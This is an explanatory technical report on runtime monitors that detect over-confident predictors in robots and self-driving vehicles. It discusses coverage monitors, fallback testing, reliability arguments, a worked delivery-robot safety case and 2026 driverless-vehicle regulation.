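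The monitor uses adaptive conformal prediction to set a margin, with a target of covering 90% of prediction errors. When an error exceeds the margin, the monitor lowers its permitted miss rate by 0.45 percentage points, which tends to widen the margin. When an error is within the margin, it raises the permitted rate by 0.05 points. This corrects for over-confidence but does not report it, since the alarm indicates a likely collision. The coverage guarantee needs no assumption about the data, but it is weak over short periods. With these settings, it ensures only about 79.5% coverage over 200 steps, the maximum length of a corridor run.

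The table shows the share of safety violations in the corridor that the monitor predicted and, in brackets, the share of its alarms that were correct.

| Condition | Fixed margin | Adaptive margin |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 66% (68%) | 90% (56%) |
| Strong sensor noise | 90% (79%) | 96% (61%) |
| 5 of 21 laser beams missing | 56% (85%) | 56% (92%) |

In normal conditions, the adaptive margin predicted many more violations than the fixed margin, but nearly half of its alarms were false. With missing beams, it predicted no more violations than the fixed margin did. On average, its warnings came about three to five steps ahead, out of a maximum of five.

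Lin and colleagues' simulation had no fallback, so it is unclear whether five steps are enough to avoid a collision. They also assumed that the monitor knows the exact positions of the car and all obstacles. The monitor would therefore need major changes to help the cliff robot, whose main problem is an unreliable estimate of its own position.

### Whether the fallback works

Measuring the last factor requires a closed-loop test, in which an alarm changes what the system does next. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (Tsai and Hariri, 2026) reports such a test in a driving simulator. The faults were bad commands from a mission planner, such as skipping a required checkpoint or entering a restricted area. The results therefore don't measure how well a monitor detects over-confidence, but they show how an alarm can fail to improve the outcome.

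They compared several monitors over 108 simulated missions each. When a monitor rejected a command, the vehicle slowed down and followed its lane.

| Monitor | Faults detected | Missions completed | Fallback activations per mission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 44% | 0 |
| Check of the current state | 41% | 44% | 30.3 |
| Check of predicted future states | 59% | 73% | 5.4 |

Checking the current state detected 41% of the faults but did not increase the number of completed missions, because the alarms often came too late. Checking future states prevented about half of the failures that occurred without a monitor.

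A higher detection rate did not always mean more completed missions. When the monitor looked one step ahead, it detected 97% of future problems, and the vehicle completed 52% of missions. When it looked eight steps ahead, it detected 75%, and the vehicle completed 73% of missions.

Tsai and Hariri also examined 30 missions that failed despite the monitor. The fallback had activated in all 30. Dense traffic was a factor in 21 of these failures, and late or missing detection in nine. A better fallback would probably help more than a better monitor here. In tests without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of acceptable commands, depending on how far ahead it looked.

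The choice of fallback needs the same kind of test for over-confidence, because responding to an alarm can do harm, as it did in Han and Qu's forecasting system.

None of these studies compared accidents with and without an over-confidence monitor. An engineer can estimate the factors in the product separately, but the overall benefit is still unmeasured.

### Numerical credit for detection

Safety requirements often set a maximum failure probability. If a monitor catches some of a component's failures, the component may be allowed to fail more often. *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) applies this reasoning to a camera component that recognises stop signs in Germany. The component may miss a sign without a warning in at most 0.2% of cases, and the developer must show this with 99.99% confidence.

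They calculate the permitted failure rate in three steps:

1. **Testing alone.** The limit is 0.002. In a test with 100,000 images of stop signs, the component must miss fewer than 149.
2. **Use outside the intended conditions.** The car may cross the border or meet a new sign design in 0.05% of cases. Kläs and colleagues assume that the component always fails there, which lowers the limit to (0.002 − 0.0005)/(1 − 0.0005), or about 0.0015.
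3. **Runtime detection.** In a sample of 200 failures, a detector flags 85. The observed detection rate is 42.5%, but the lower confidence limit is only about 30%. The permitted failure rate becomes 0.0015/(1 − 0.0005 − 0.30), or about 0.0021.

In the test with 100,000 images, the detector raises the permitted number of missed signs from about 105 to about 160.

The formula slightly overstates the detector's benefit because it also subtracts detections for the 0.05% of cases outside the intended conditions, but the error is negligible. More seriously, the component would still fail. With 200 misses in 100,000 images, the upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 0.0026, above even the relaxed limit. The detector would have to flag about 110 of the 200 misses, rather than the 85 in the example, for the component to pass.

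The calculation also assumes that every detected failure ends safely. If the fallback worked in only 80% of cases, the credit would shrink from 30% to 24%, and the permitted failure rate would fall from 0.0021 to about 0.0020. The calculation leaves out false alarms too, so a detector that flagged every image would get full credit, even though the car could never use the component normally.

Another assumption is that the detector works as well on the road as it did on the test images. Kläs and colleagues give no credit to general detectors of unfamiliar inputs, because nobody can collect a representative sample of everything outside the intended conditions. They do give credit to a GPS check that the car is in Germany, which raises the permitted rate to 0.0025.

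Errors in the test data can cancel the benefit of a monitor. If 0.1% of the labels are wrong, and each wrong label might hide a failure, the limit with runtime detection falls from 0.0021 to 0.0011, a drop larger than the increase from adding the detector.

A coverage monitor can add safety by shortening the time that a system operates with an over-confident predictor, although it cannot flag individual outputs as the stop-sign detector does. Suppose a robot's coverage drops to 80%, and engineers would otherwise find the fault at a weekly inspection, after 84 hours on average. A Shiryaev–Roberts monitor that needs about 410 predictions would find it in seven minutes. If accidents are equally likely at any time during the fault and the fallback works, the expected number of accidents falls by more than 99%. The reduction is smaller for milder faults, which take longer to detect.

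### Why failure rates can't simply be multiplied

Suppose a predictor and its monitor each fail in 1% of situations. They fail together in 0.01% of situations, the product of the two rates, only if their failures are independent, and they usually aren't.

For example, suppose 10% of situations involve fog. The predictor and the monitor never fail in clear weather, and each fails in 10% of foggy situations, so each has an overall failure rate of 1%. Even if their failures are independent within the fog, both fail in 10% × 10% × 10% = 0.1% of all situations. This is ten times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates.

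Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, give the general formula. Two channels protect a system, and an accident requires both to fail. If their average failure probabilities are p_A and p_B, the probability that both fail is

p_A × p_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

where θ_A and θ_B are the channels' failure probabilities in each kind of situation. The covariance is positive if the same situations tend to be difficult for both. In the fog example it is 0.0009, nine times the product itself.

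A predictor and its monitor can fail together for many reasons. If the forecast of a pedestrian's position and the later measurement of it both rely on the same misaligned camera, both can be wrong in the same direction. The monitor then counts the forecast as correct, although the car has misjudged where the pedestrian is. The fallback may depend on the same conditions, since dense traffic or poor visibility can also make a safe stop harder.

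Littlewood and Rushby found an exception for a second channel simple enough to be free of faults. Their work grew out of the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear power station in Britain, where either of two systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could credibly claim that it had no faults. The secondary system is hard-wired and much simpler.

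They call a channel perfect if it would never fail in a critical way, however long it operated. Let p_A be the probability that the complex channel fails when needed, and let q_B be the probability that the simple channel is not perfect. The argument has three steps:

1. The system can fail only if the complex channel fails and the simple one is imperfect.
2. To be cautious, assume that an imperfect simple channel always fails when the complex one does.
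3. Whether the simple channel is perfect doesn't change from one situation to the next. If p_A and q_B are known, a failure of the complex channel in one situation therefore says nothing about whether the simple channel is perfect.

The probability of system failure is therefore at most p_A × q_B. If p_A is one in 1,000 and there is a 1% chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the bound is one in 100,000.

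Assessors don't know either probability exactly, and a mistake in the shared safety requirements could affect both channels. Littlewood and Rushby therefore add a term C for common causes and suggest a cautious value of one in 100,000. This brings the total in this example to two in 100,000, half of it from C. Improving either channel would do little to reduce the risk from shared mistakes.

In *Modelling the probability of failure on demand*, Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues extend the approach to a channel that is only "quasi-perfect", with an extremely small failure probability.

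A coverage monitor doesn't qualify for either version. Its code may be short enough to verify completely, but correct code still misses mild faults and detects severe ones late. The chance that the monitor is imperfect at preventing accidents is therefore 100%, so adding it doesn't improve the bound. A better candidate is a simple mechanical sensor that stops the cliff robot's wheels when the ground disappears in front of them. An engineer could try to show that this sensor would never fail critically, at least on the kinds of ground where the robot operates.

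Multiplication is valid for an ordinary monitor if the second factor is the share of the predictor's failures that the monitor misses. Kläs and colleagues measure detection this way, using a sample of actual failures. In the fog example, the monitor misses 10% of the predictor's failures, so 1% × 10% gives the correct answer of 0.1%. It is difficult to find enough failures to measure this share accurately.

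### Retraining the predictor

A monitor's measured detection rate applies only to the version of the predictor it was tested with. Retraining changes which errors the predictor makes, so the same monitor may detect a different share of them.

Lin and colleagues measured this effect for their racing cars. They fine-tuned the trajectory predictor on cases with large forecast errors. The fine-tuned version did better on difficult parts of the course but worse on some of the rest, so they kept the original too and selected between them during operation. With five laser beams missing, the share of safety violations the monitor predicted rose from 56% to 94%, and its average warning time rose from 3.1 to 4.75 steps, but the share of alarms that were correct fell from 92% to 76%. With strong sensor noise, the share of correct alarms rose from 61% to 79%, while the share of violations predicted hardly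 changed.

These improvements are unsurprising because Lin and colleagues' monitor relies on the predictor's forecasts. A separate monitor could become less effective when the predictor is retrained. Suppose a predictor makes 200 errors in a test and the monitor detects 85 of them. Retraining removes 100 errors, including 70 that the monitor could detect. The monitor now detects only 15 of the remaining 100, so its detection rate falls from 42.5% to 15%. The system is still safer, because undetected errors have fallen from 115 to 85. But an engineer who assumed the old detection rate still applied would expect only about 58 undetected errors.

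The new rate is also harder to measure when the predictor makes fewer errors. Detecting 21 of 50 errors gives an observed rate of 42%, almost the same as detecting 85 of 200, but the lower limit at 99.99% confidence is about 18% instead of about 30%. A developer who retrains the predictor may therefore need a much larger test to keep the same credit for the monitor.

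## Building the safety-case argument

A delivery robot's position estimator illustrates a complete argument. Suppose an operator runs 50 robots on city pavements, each moving at 1 m/s. The main hazard is that a robot crosses the kerb into traffic, so the planner keeps it at least five of the estimator's stated standard deviations from the kerb. Every 20 metres, the robot passes a marker at a surveyed position and measures its true position to within a few centimetres. Before the estimator uses the marker to correct itself, the monitor checks whether the estimator's stated 90% interval for the distance to the kerb contains the true distance. A working day of about 11 hours gives about 2,000 checks per robot.

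The monitor uses the Shiryaev–Roberts method with a threshold of 40,000, a two-point tolerance and p_alt = 0.8. It restarts each morning. The operator's top claim is:

*If coverage falls to 80% or lower, then with at least 90% probability the monitor raises an alarm within 1,000 checks and the robot reaches a safe state. The chance that it crosses the kerb before the alarm is below 5%.*

The claim starts at 80% instead of the tolerance limit of 88% because this monitor can't reliably detect milder faults within a day.

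### Five supporting claims

| Claim | Evidence | Main assumption | Strongest defeater |
|---|---|---|---|
| **False alarms:** an acceptable estimator causes an alarm on at most 5% of days | The theorem for the detector, plus null runs | Coverage is at least 88% at each marker, whatever happened at earlier ones | A surveyor misplaced all the markers on one street, so misses cluster |
| **Detection:** at 80% coverage or lower, an alarm comes within 1,000 checks at least 95% of the time | A sweep with about 181 runs per fault | Real faults produce misses like the simulated ones | The fault affects only one kind of street, and the average hides it |
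| **Outcome data:** the markers show the estimator's true errors | Survey records and tests of the marker camera | Errors on marked streets resemble those elsewhere | The robot fails to see markers when its position estimate is badly wrong |
| **Timing:** the chance of crossing the kerb before the alarm is below 5% | A hazard analysis that uses the measured delays | Large errors are as rare as a normal distribution implies | Severe faults cause harm sooner than the monitor can respond |
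| **Response:** the robot reaches a safe state after at least 95% of alarms | Closed-loop trials | The fallback works without a good position estimate | The alarm comes while the robot is crossing a road |

Detection and response may each fail up to 5% of the time, so both succeed at least 90% of the time, even if their failures are related.

Bloomfield and colleagues divide a similar argument into claims about the sensor, the monitor and the recovery action, with a further claim that justifies combining them. They list a lack of independence between sensor and monitor as one defeater for the combination. The delivery robot would have this problem if it used the same camera to estimate its position and read the markers. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest giving the monitor a different kind of input or a separate computer. Otherwise, the engineer has to justify some dependence and allow for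 it when assessing confidence.

### Markers the robot doesn't see

The defeater for outcome data can disable the monitor completely. Suppose true coverage is 80%, but when the robot's interval is wrong, it looks for the marker in the wrong place and sees only half of these markers. Out of 100 markers, it records 80 hits and 10 misses. Measured coverage is then 89%, which is within the tolerance, and the evidence of over-confidence tends to shrink.

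Counting every unseen marker as a miss would solve this but cause false alarms. If parked vans hide 10% of the markers, a calibrated estimator would appear to have 81% coverage. It is better to track the share of unseen markers separately and investigate if it rises. The operator also needs some reference positions from unmarked streets, for example from a survey vehicle that follows a few robots each month.

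### Whether the alarm comes in time

The next table compares the speed of the monitor with the speed of the hazard. It assumes that errors are normally distributed and independent from one marker to the next, and that the robot always travels at its minimum distance from the kerb.

| Coverage | Actual spread relative to stated spread | Chance of being over the kerb, per marker | Average number of checks before the alarm | Chance of having crossed by then |
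|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85% | 1.14 | 1 in 165,000 | no reliable alarm | – |
| 80% | 1.28 | 1 in 20,000 | 410 | 2% |
| 70% | 1.59 | 1 in 1,200 | 120 | 10% |
| 60% | 1.95 | 1 in 190 | 72 | 32% |
| 50% | 2.44 | 1 in 50 | 51 | 65% |

The monitor detects severe faults sooner, but the risk of crossing the kerb grows faster than the detection delay shrinks, so the timing claim holds only when coverage is between about 75% and 80%. A better bet would not fix this, because even one designed for 50% coverage would need about 25 checks, and the robot would have a 40% chance of crossing the kerb first.

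The operator therefore has to narrow the top claim and cover severe faults in another way. A simple kerb-edge sensor that stops the wheels, like the one suggested for the cliff robot, would work regardless of the position estimate or how common large errors are.

### What the robot does after an alarm

Stopping is a good response on a wide pavement but dangerous in the middle of a road. There, the fallback could instead finish the crossing using only obstacle sensors, stop on the far side and call a remote operator. The trials should include alarms at the worst moments, because an average over ordinary pavement would provide little evidence about crossings.

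Bloomfield and colleagues also list overzealous monitors as a defeater, since unnecessary interventions can themselves be unsafe. At the 5% limit, the fleet of 50 could have 2.5 false alarms a day. If the robots spend 10% of their time on road crossings, about one false alarm every four days would happen there. The response claim has to cover false alarms as well as correct ones.

### How much of this Valentin's evidence supports

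Valentin's theorem supports the claim about false alarms if coverage is correct given the earlier results. The experiment doesn't check that condition, because it has no run without drift. Valentin leaves tests that account for dependence between predictions to future work. Dependence is less of a problem for the delivery robot than for Valentin's simulated robot, because the correction at each marker removes most of the error that would otherwise carry over to the next check.

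In the drift sweep, alarms became more frequent as the drift grew, which partly supports the detection claim. But the monitor missed 11 of 20 runs at the largest drift, so it doesn't meet a 95% requirement. The delivery robot's operator would also need a new sweep, because the robot's estimator, faults and source of outcomes are different from those in this one.

Neither the theorem nor the sweep supports the other three claims. The simulator supplied every outcome, nothing in the experiment could cause harm, and the experiment ended at the alarm.

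Valentin's tolerance is useful for wording the claims, because an engineer can test a statement like "true coverage is at most two points below nominal" and a certifier can understand it. The tolerance only partly resembles the integrity-risk budget in satellite navigation, to which Valentin compares it. That budget limits the probability of a dangerous error, while a coverage tolerance doesn't indicate how dangerous the extra errors are. The timing claim has to connect those errors to danger.

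### The same checks as a long-term indicator

During a mission, the monitor uses the marker checks as a safety mechanism to stop an individual robot. Over weeks and months, the operator can use the same data for a safety performance indicator to test whether the safety case is still true.

These uses suit different faults. At 85% coverage, a robot would cross the kerb about once every 80 working days on average, so there is time for a slower test. The operator could count each robot's hits at the end of the day and investigate if there are 1,715 or fewer in 2,000 checks. If the checks are independent, a robot with 88% coverage would fail this test about once in 1,000 days, while one with 85% coverage would fail it on 83% of days. At 80% coverage, however, the robot would have a 9% chance of crossing the kerb before the daily count, compared with 2% with the mission monitor.

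The indicator has to track each robot's coverage as well as the fleet's. If one robot's coverage drops to 60% while the other 49 stay at 90%, fleet coverage is still 89.4%.

The number of alarms can provide a second indicator. The fleet completes 1,500 robot-days in 30 days, so the false-alarm claim allows an average of at most 75 alarms in that time. If alarms on different days are independent, 90 or more would be strong enough evidence that either some estimators are over-confident or the monitor raises more false alarms than the safety case states.

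A method for choosing such indicators comes from Hawkins and Ryan Conmy (2023), in *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems*. It starts from the finished safety case:

1. Go through each claim, assumption and piece of evidence, and ask what could happen in service to defeat it.
2. Name the evidence that would show this had happened.
3. Define what to monitor, how to measure it, and the value that triggers a review.

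Their triggers for a self-driving car's object detector include missing over 10% more pedestrians per 1,000 miles than in testing, running an unapproved software version, using a camera that nobody has calibrated for six months, and receiving images unlike those in the test set. For the delivery robot, the same method would have the operator watch for moved markers, new wheels, and streets that the original tests did not include.

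The 10% trigger is meant as an early warning, because in the example the test results were comfortably better than the requirement. The trigger needs a large sample, though. If a fleet averages 100 misses per review period and nothing has changed, chance alone will push the count more than 10% above that in about one period in seven.

After a trigger, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy ask engineers to find every part of the argument that the result affects. The engineers must then either document why the claim still holds or act, for example by lowering the speed limit, avoiding certain areas or grounding the fleet. One rebuttal they accept is that the trigger came from unusual conditions that are unlikely to recur. This could be true, but it would also be an easy way to dismiss an inconvenient result, so the operator should decide in advance what evidence such a rebuttal needs. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy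 have so far only illustrated the method with an example, and they leave trials by independent engineers to future work.

### What a lack of alarms is worth

An operator may want to cite months without an alarm as evidence that the estimators are calibrated. The strength of this evidence depends on how likely the monitor would have been to raise an alarm if the estimators were miscalibrated.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that a robot has a certain fault, and false alarms are rare enough to ignore. If the monitor misses the fault in 55% of missions, as Valentin's did at the largest drift, one mission without an alarm lowers the probability of the fault only to about 6%. If the monitor missed the fault in just 5% of missions, the probability would fall to about 0.6%.

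Repeated missions without an alarm are useful evidence against a fault if the monitor misses faults only by chance. After ten independent missions without an alarm, even with the weak monitor, the probability of a fault would fall below 0.1%. But some monitors can never detect a particular fault, such as one that occurs only on unmarked streets. If there is a 20% chance that the monitor cannot detect the fault, the probability of a fault never falls below about 2%, however many missions pass without an alarm. The best way to reduce this doubt is to introduce faults in tests and check whether the monitor detects them.

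### Updating confidence with subjective logic

Herd and Heinemann propose a way to update a safety case automatically from field results. They use subjective logic, which describes a claim by three numbers that add up to 1: belief, disbelief and uncertainty. If r observations support the claim and s count against it, then

- belief = r/(r + s + 2)
- disbelief = s/(r + s + 2)
- uncertainty = 2/(r + s + 2)

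In testing, one traffic cone detector found 2,334 cones and missed 106. These counts give the claim about its performance a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.001. Some uncertainty is then added because the test data may have unknown flaws.

In operation, a frame violates the indicator if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The update has three steps:

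1. Count the violations in a window of ten frames and turn the counts into an opinion about the indicator.
2. Combine this with the opinion about the claim, which amounts to adding the two sets of counts.
3. Move part of the belief to disbelief, in proportion to the evidence of violations.

They write this as

ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

where ω is the opinion about the claim and ω_SPI the opinion about the indicator. The symbol ⊕ stands for the second step and ⊠ for the third, while ¬ swaps belief and disbelief.

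Suppose three of the ten frames are violations, so the disbelief in the indicator is 3/12, or 25%. If the third step moves 25% of the belief in the claim, that belief drops from 0.956 to 0.716. Without that step, it would drop only to 0.955, because ten frames have little effect alongside 2,440 test results.

Herd and Heinemann ran the method in a driving simulator. In one scene, the detector missed several cones, probably because some of them hid others. Belief in the claim fell and then recovered slowly. The simulator supplied the true position of every cone, so the demonstration doesn't show how to obtain outcomes on a real road. It also doesn't compare the final belief with the detector's actual reliability.

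### The objection that this isn't Bayesian

A standard Bayesian update would stop after the second step. The third step counts the violations again and gives them much more weight. In the example above, it has the same effect as reclassifying 585 earlier successes as failures.

Herd and Heinemann deliberately depart from Bayesian updating because they put responsiveness ahead of an exact probability. They argue that a violation is a safety-critical signal that calls for prompt action, whereas a period without violations is only weak evidence that accumulates slowly.

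This is a good reason to act quickly but a weaker reason to change the estimate. Suppose every window of ten frames has exactly one violation. After ten windows, the paper's rule would reduce belief from 0.96 to about 0.41, again assuming that the share moved equals the disbelief in the indicator. Adding the counts instead would leave it at 0.95. The lower number may be a useful warning, but an engineer can't use it as a probability in a risk calculation. It would be safer to keep a standard estimate for such calculations and set a separate rule for when violations require action.

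The problem would be especially bad for a coverage monitor, because about 10% of outcomes should fall outside a calibrated predictor's 90% intervals. If each miss counted as a violation, belief in even a perfectly calibrated predictor would eventually collapse. The operator would have to count only events that are rare for a calibrated predictor, such as a failed daily check on the number of misses.

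The second step is also flawed because it adds the number of cones in the test results to the number of frames in the field results. A frame in which the detector misses four of ten nearby cones is below the threshold, so it counts in favour of a claim that rests on a detection rate of 96%.

The method also assumes that windows are independent, although a row of hidden cones can affect several consecutive windows. Herd and Heinemann plan to relax this assumption, and they suggest reacting only when a drop in confidence persists. Waiting for a persistent drop would reduce unnecessary responses but lose some of the speed that motivated the rule.

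### Separate estimates for each situation

*CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) addresses a different weakness, that a single estimate for all conditions can hide a dangerous condition. The method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as clear daytime or rainy night, and keeps separate counts for each. It also estimates how often each situation occurs and uses these frequencies to calculate an overall figure.

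They tested it on an object detector and a public set of driving images. The results for detecting people show why the separation matters.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All conditions together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy, night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
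| Foggy, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

The overall rate is almost the same as the rate in clear daylight, so it does not show the problem in fog. The foggy sample has only 22 people, and some may come from the same few images, so the rate in fog is very uncertain. But 17 misses in 22 is enough reason to restrict use in fog until there are more data.

When the current situation is uncertain, Herd and colleagues split each observation between the possible situations in proportion to their probabilities. If the probability of clear weather is 80% and that of fog is 20%, a miss adds 0.8 to the clear-weather misses and 0.2 to the fog misses. This update, too, is only approximately Bayesian, because it ignores that a miss is itself evidence of fog, where misses are more common. With miss rates of 35% in clear weather and 75% in fog, a full Bayesian calculation would assign about 0.35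 of the miss to fog. The simpler rule therefore tends to make the difficult situation look safer than it is.

Assigning results to the wrong situation can do more damage. Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into other categories and found that the estimates for rare situations became too optimistic. By their formulas, moving 1% of the clear-day results into the foggy category would raise its estimated detection rate from 25% to about 51%. They report that uncertainty grows as more results go into the wrong category, but their formula implies the opposite, because uncertainty depends only on the number of observations. In this example it would fall from 0.083 to 0.030, so the estimate would be wrong but appear more certain.

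The method also never discounts old data, as Herd and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose the delivery robot has 90% coverage over 10,000 checks in one situation, and coverage then drops to 80%. The estimate would stay above 88% for another 2,500 checks. Separate estimates therefore need a change detector or a limit on the age of the data.

The approach is practical for a fleet as long as markers are available. The 50 robots make 100,000 checks a day, so a situation that occurs 0.1% of the time gets about 100 checks a day. Collecting the roughly 600 outcomes needed to confirm 88% coverage, if the true figure is 90%, would take six days. The number of situations is a harder problem because each added yes-or-no condition doubles it. Ten such conditions give 1,024 situations, many of which would have almost no data.

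### Standards and rules in late 2026

UL 4600 is the standard closest to this kind of argument. Its third edition, UL's *Evaluation of Autonomous Products* (2023), covers how to build and evaluate a safety argument for vehicles that operate without human supervision. UL Standards & Engagement's *Autonomous Trucking Incorporated Into Third Edition of UL 4600* (2023) explains that this edition added self-driving trucks. If the safety case contained a claim about coverage, the daily coverage count could serve as one of the safety performance indicators the standard requires.

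ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification for artificial intelligence in road vehicles, extends safety assurance into operation, as does the 2024 machine-learning guidance from EASA, the European aviation regulator.

The largest recent change came on 24 June 2026, when the UN's vehicle-regulation forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The regulation, UN Regulation No. 185, relies more on a safety management system, a safety case, and in-service monitoring and reporting than on fixed tests with pass marks, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Manufacturers must have their safety management audited and must monitor performance continuously after deployment (UN News, 2026). A parallel UN technical regulation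 also requires a safety case and monitoring after deployment (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026).

These rules give manufacturers a reason to collect the data that a coverage indicator needs, but a general duty to monitor performance does not by itself require them to check stated uncertainty. A manufacturer could report collisions and hard braking for years without learning whether its position intervals are too narrow.

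National and regional rules are at different stages:

- **European Union:** The type-approval regulation for fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to document that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its lifetime, according to its recitals on EUR-Lex.
- **China:** The government published a mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026. It applies to new vehicle types from July 2027 and to all types from July 2028, GlobalAutoRegs reports.
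- **United States:** In October 2026, the road-safety regulator NHTSA submitted a list of potential chapters to the UN's automated-driving group. The list in GlobalAutoRegs (2026) includes safety cases and continuous safety monitoring.

The delivery robot may not fit these vehicle rules. UN expert groups concluded that delivery robots might need their own vehicle category in future, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Regulatory fitness for Automated Driving Systems* (2026). The robot's operator could still use UL 4600 to structure the safety case.

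It is unclear whether any operator's published safety case cites a calibration monitor. Valentin's robot, Hawkins and Ryan Conmy's car, and the cone detector are all researchers' examples. An operator that cited such a monitor would need to publish the monitor's false-alarm and detection rates and the source of its outcome data before outsiders could judge the claim.
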